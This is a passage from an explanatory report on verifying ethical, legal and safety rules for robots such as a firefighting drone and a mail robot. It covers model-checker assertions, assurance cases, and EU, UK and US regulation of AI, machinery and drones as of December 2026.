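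Small panels also miss minority views. If one person in ten would object to a rule, a randomly chosen panel of five has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of including nobody who objects. Real panels aren't random, and experts may anticipate objections they don't share. But five people from similar professions could easily agree on a rule that many users would dislike.

Some of the findings don't depend on the number of participants, because a single counterexample in the model is enough to show that a design breaks a rule. The studies are also good evidence that specialists can write usable rules with some help and that the tools find real conflicts. They are much weaker evidence that the method will work for other kinds of robot, and Getir Yaman and colleagues say it needs more case studies in different domains.

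The studies in the table don't test whether people are better off with a robot that has passed the checks. To test this, researchers would have to give users two versions of the same robot, one developed with the method and one without, and record how often each one exposed them, overrode their wishes or failed to get help. They would need to count these events from users' accounts or independent observation, because the robot's log would contain any mistakes its sensors made.

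## Using the result as evidence of compliance

An outside assessor can confirm a passed check more easily than most safety evidence, because running it again with the same rules, RoboChart model and tools should give the same result. Nobody can repeat a test flight so exactly. But the result concerns one property of a model, and the assessor has to decide something much broader, such as whether the drone may fly near people.

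### Where a passed check fits in an argument

An assurance case connects a broad claim to its evidence by breaking the claim into narrower ones until a test, proof or document can support each one directly. Engineers often draw the case in Goal Structuring Notation, which also has symbols for assumptions, context and the reasoning behind each step. Some safety standards, including ISO 26262 for road vehicles, require an assurance case.

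Suppose the claim is that people near the warehouse get a warning within two seconds when the firefighting drone starts filming. It needs at least these supports:

| Narrower claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An alarm is a suitable warning | Legal advice and a record of what stakeholders decided |
| The design sounds the alarm in time whenever it reads that a person is nearby | FDR's result for Rule2 |
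| The vision software detects people who are nearby | Tests in smoke and darkness |
| The code keeps to the design's timing | Measurements on the drone |
| People can hear the alarm | Sound measurements around the warehouse |

The model checker supports only one of the five.

Yan and colleagues automate most of the path from a written requirement to its place in the case. One of their examples is an industrial robot that uses high voltage to charge paint particles, where a spark could start a fire. The controller must set its target voltage to zero when the 24-volt power supply goes off. The work goes like this:

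1. An engineer enters the requirement in a template, in the form "When ... occurs, ... shall also be seen", using event names from the RoboChart model. This takes five to ten minutes.
2. A program turns the completed template into an assertion for the model checker.
3. RoboTool translates the model and runs the check.
4. Another program attaches the result to the matching claim in the assurance case and removes any older result.

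With shorter names, the template produces this assertion:

```
Spec = CHAOS(Events) [| {PowerOff} |>
         (RUN({PowerOff}) △ (SetPoint.0 → Spec))
```

`CHAOS` allows anything to happen until the power goes off. From then on, `RUN` allows only repeated power-off signals until the target voltage becomes zero, and then the process starts again.

An assessor should read the assertion as well as the English requirement, because the two differ. A controller that froze as soon as the power went off would satisfy the assertion without ever setting the voltage to zero, so the design also needs a deadlock check. The printed assertion also differs from the template. After the first power cut, it continues as the process for another requirement, about the controller's output signal. This may be a misprint, but if FDR checked the assertion as printed, it tested the target voltage only for the first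 power cut.

The step from evidence to claim needs the same scrutiny. For a mail robot, the main claim is that the robot delivers the mail. Three requirements support it:

- The chance of running out of power at any particular office is below 0.5.
- The robot makes more than eight moves on average before its battery is empty.
- At least one possible run exists in which the robot never gets stuck.

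PRISM confirmed that the robot's chance of running out of power was within the limit of 0.5 at each of the eight offices. But if that chance were 12% at every office, and the robot stopped for good once its battery was empty, it would run out of power somewhere in 8 × 0.12 = 96% of runs. It could meet all three requirements and still leave most of the mail undelivered. Yan and colleagues probably chose these numbers to demonstrate the tool, but an assessor who saw only that all three requirements were met could easily miss the problem.

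Their other two case studies cover an underwater vehicle's safety monitor and the screw-removing robot. The four case studies have 12 assertions in total. The generated assertions gave the same verdicts as those earlier researchers had written by hand, where these existed. The researchers acknowledge that the models are small. None of the examples uses SLEEC rules. The deadline template also has no place for an "unless", so most of the drone's rules would need a new template.

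The automatic update keeps the case up to date with the design, but it also hides old failures. When a check fails, the case records the failure but not the counterexample. Developers should therefore keep their own history of failures and repairs.

### What the law requires in December 2026

The laws discussed here mostly require risk assessment, testing and documentation. A passed check can contribute to all three, although none of the laws requires a formal proof.

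The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, testing against measures chosen in advance, technical documentation, logs and human oversight. These requirements do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A developer who follows a harmonised standard, one that the EU has officially recognised for this purpose, is legally presumed to meet the matching requirement. Only one such standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Passing a SLEEC check does not give a developer this presumption.

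The dressing robot could come under the earlier date, because Annex III includes emotion recognition and the robot may infer distress from faces and voices. The duty to tell people about emotion recognition has applied since 2 August 2026, with some exceptions for law enforcement. This duty suits a rule on behaviour, but the notice must come no later than the first exposure, while a SLEEC response follows its trigger. The trigger therefore has to be an event before that exposure, such as the user entering the room, and the robot must not start reading emotions until it has given the notice.

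The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027, with no transition period, according to Hansato's *EU Machinery Regulation 2027* (2026), a guide for importers. Until then, the 2006 Machinery Directive remains in force. The new regulation requires manufacturers to assess risks, meet its health and safety requirements and document how they did so. For some machines, including those whose safety functions rely on self-evolving machine learning, an outside body must take part in the assessment.

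The July amendment also took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028 (*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*). In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Ståhl and Romani (2026) object on behalf of European trade unions that machinery has no equivalent AI-specific duties in the meantime. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards, but a standard can't create a protection that the law doesn't contain. The criticism is fair, although the general duty to make machines safe still covers a robot arm that injures someone, whatever software controls it.

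The Windsor Framework for Northern Ireland also lists the Machinery Regulation among its EU laws (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, 2026). Great Britain has its own machinery regulations. A dressing robot for people with impairments might also count as a medical device, which would bring in further rules.

**Drones in Europe and the UK.** A drone flying beyond its pilot's sight usually falls into the "specific" category of Regulation 2019/947, and its operator normally needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. Most applicants use SORA (Specific Operations Risk Assessment), and the UK has used its own version since April 2025. SORA requires stronger evidence as the risk rises. An operator's own declaration may be enough at the lowest level. Higher levels require supporting evidence such as tests or analysis, and the highest levels require an outside check. A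 formal result could form part of the analysis.

The EU's common aviation rules exempt firefighting flights under the control of a public authority. The same drone might therefore come under different rules depending on whether the warehouse's owner or the fire brigade operates it.

**Drones in the United States.** Operators still need waivers to fly drones beyond their sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed a general framework, Part 108, in August 2025, but the final version was still under federal review on 3 December 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*). DLA Piper (2025) advises manufacturers to prepare to follow standards that the FAA accepts, and operators to prepare to develop training, safety and cybersecurity programmes.

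One proposed duty already has the shape of a SLEEC rule. PolicyRisk's *FAA Reopens Debate on Drones Flying Beyond Pilot's Line of Sight* (2026) summarises it as giving drones priority over crewed aircraft, except those that broadcast their position by a system called ADS-B. A team might write:

`when AircraftDetected and broadcastingPosition then GiveWay within 5 seconds`

The five seconds would be the team's own choice. DroneXL (2026) calls right of way the most contested provision in the proposal, and the FAA reopened comments on it in January. A team that encodes the proposal today could prove compliance with a rule that never becomes law.

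Each of these laws contains some duties that fit a rule on behaviour and others that don't:

| Law | Could become a rule | Could not |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Stop when a person presses the stop button | Use representative training data |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Tell the operator before the arm moves | Respond to people "adequately and appropriately" |
| EU and UK drone authorisations | Go home if the radio link fails | Show that the pilot is competent |
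| Proposed US Part 108 | Give way to aircraft broadcasting their position | Run a cybersecurity programme |

Often there may be no outside assessor. The law firm Steptoe points out that, where a product law lets manufacturers assess their own products against harmonised standards, a product doesn't need a third-party assessment just because it contains high-risk AI. The people judging the assurance case may then work for the company that built the robot.

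### Guidance on ethical design

Two voluntary standards deal more directly with ethics. BS 8611, a British guide revised in 2023, adds ethical hazards such as deception, loss of privacy and over-reliance to the usual risk assessment. A team could state many of these hazards as concerns and use N-Check, the whole-set method, to test whether its rules prevent them.

IEEE 7000, published in 2021, describes a process in which teams find out what stakeholders value, rank those values, turn them into requirements and trace the requirements through to the design. SLEEC rules could express the requirements about how the robot behaves. A team that follows IEEE 7000 can show that it did this work in an orderly way, but not that its robot treats people well.

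### A verified rule may still misread the law

A rule set contains its authors' interpretation of the law, and a court or regulator can interpret the law differently, even when the legal text looks precise. This is more likely when the text contains open-textured terms.

A data-protection authority could well decide that the operator of a drone with a perfect score on Rule2 broke the law every time the drone filmed someone. The GDPR generally requires whoever films people to tell them, at the time of filming, who is filming and why. The drone's alarm gives neither piece of information, and Rule2 lets it sound two seconds after the camera starts. European guidance on video recording recommends a notice that people can see before they enter the filmed area.

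The opposite can happen too. A drone that flies home four minutes after its alarm breaks the original five-minute rule, but probably no law.

Developers can reduce the risk by recording which legal text each rule interprets, when and on whose advice. They can also ask the regulator about a doubtful reading before they build the robot. This seems particularly important where engineers have changed a rule to suit the machine, as in the early work on the Rules of the Air. A regulator's agreement doesn't bind a court, but it is much better evidence than the engineers' own opinion.

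A court may also examine the record. A new EU directive on product liability, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, lets courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence. A failure with a documented repair is far easier to defend than missing records, so a company has good reason to keep its counterexamples, even if it is tempted to delete them.

### What to ask for

Anyone who receives a claim of "verified compliance" should ask for the items in the first column below. The other columns apply them to the firefighting drone study by Getir Yaman and colleagues.

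| Item | What the study provides | What an assessor would still want |
|---|---|---|
| The rules and their authors | 17 rules, 13 from five experts and four from the researchers | The legal text behind each legal rule, and the views of firefighters and bystanders |
| Rules left out, and why | Seven of the nine repaired rules, because the design lacks events they mention | A judgement on which of the seven the real drone could break |
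| The model and its assumptions | A state machine with instant sensor readings and a one-second time unit | Evidence that the drone's code matches it, and a decision on who starts the camera |
| Tool versions and settings | The tools and the size of the server | The exact versions and value ranges for each run, with the files to repeat it |
| Failed checks and how the team resolved them | A counterexample to the five-minute rule, which the experts narrowed, and a failure of Rule13 | A corrected design that passes Rule13 |
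| Measured sensor accuracy | None, because the study used models | How often the drone misses people in smoke or darkness, and how far off its battery readings are |
| Monitoring after release | None | Flight logs, a way for bystanders to complain, and criteria for grounding the drone |

This record is detailed for a research paper, and most of what it lacks lies outside the study's aims, but it would not justify putting the drone into service. The design fails Rule13, so an assessor should send it back to the engineers. The assessor should also rerun the check on the narrowed five-minute rule, because the published description suggests the drone could break that rule too.
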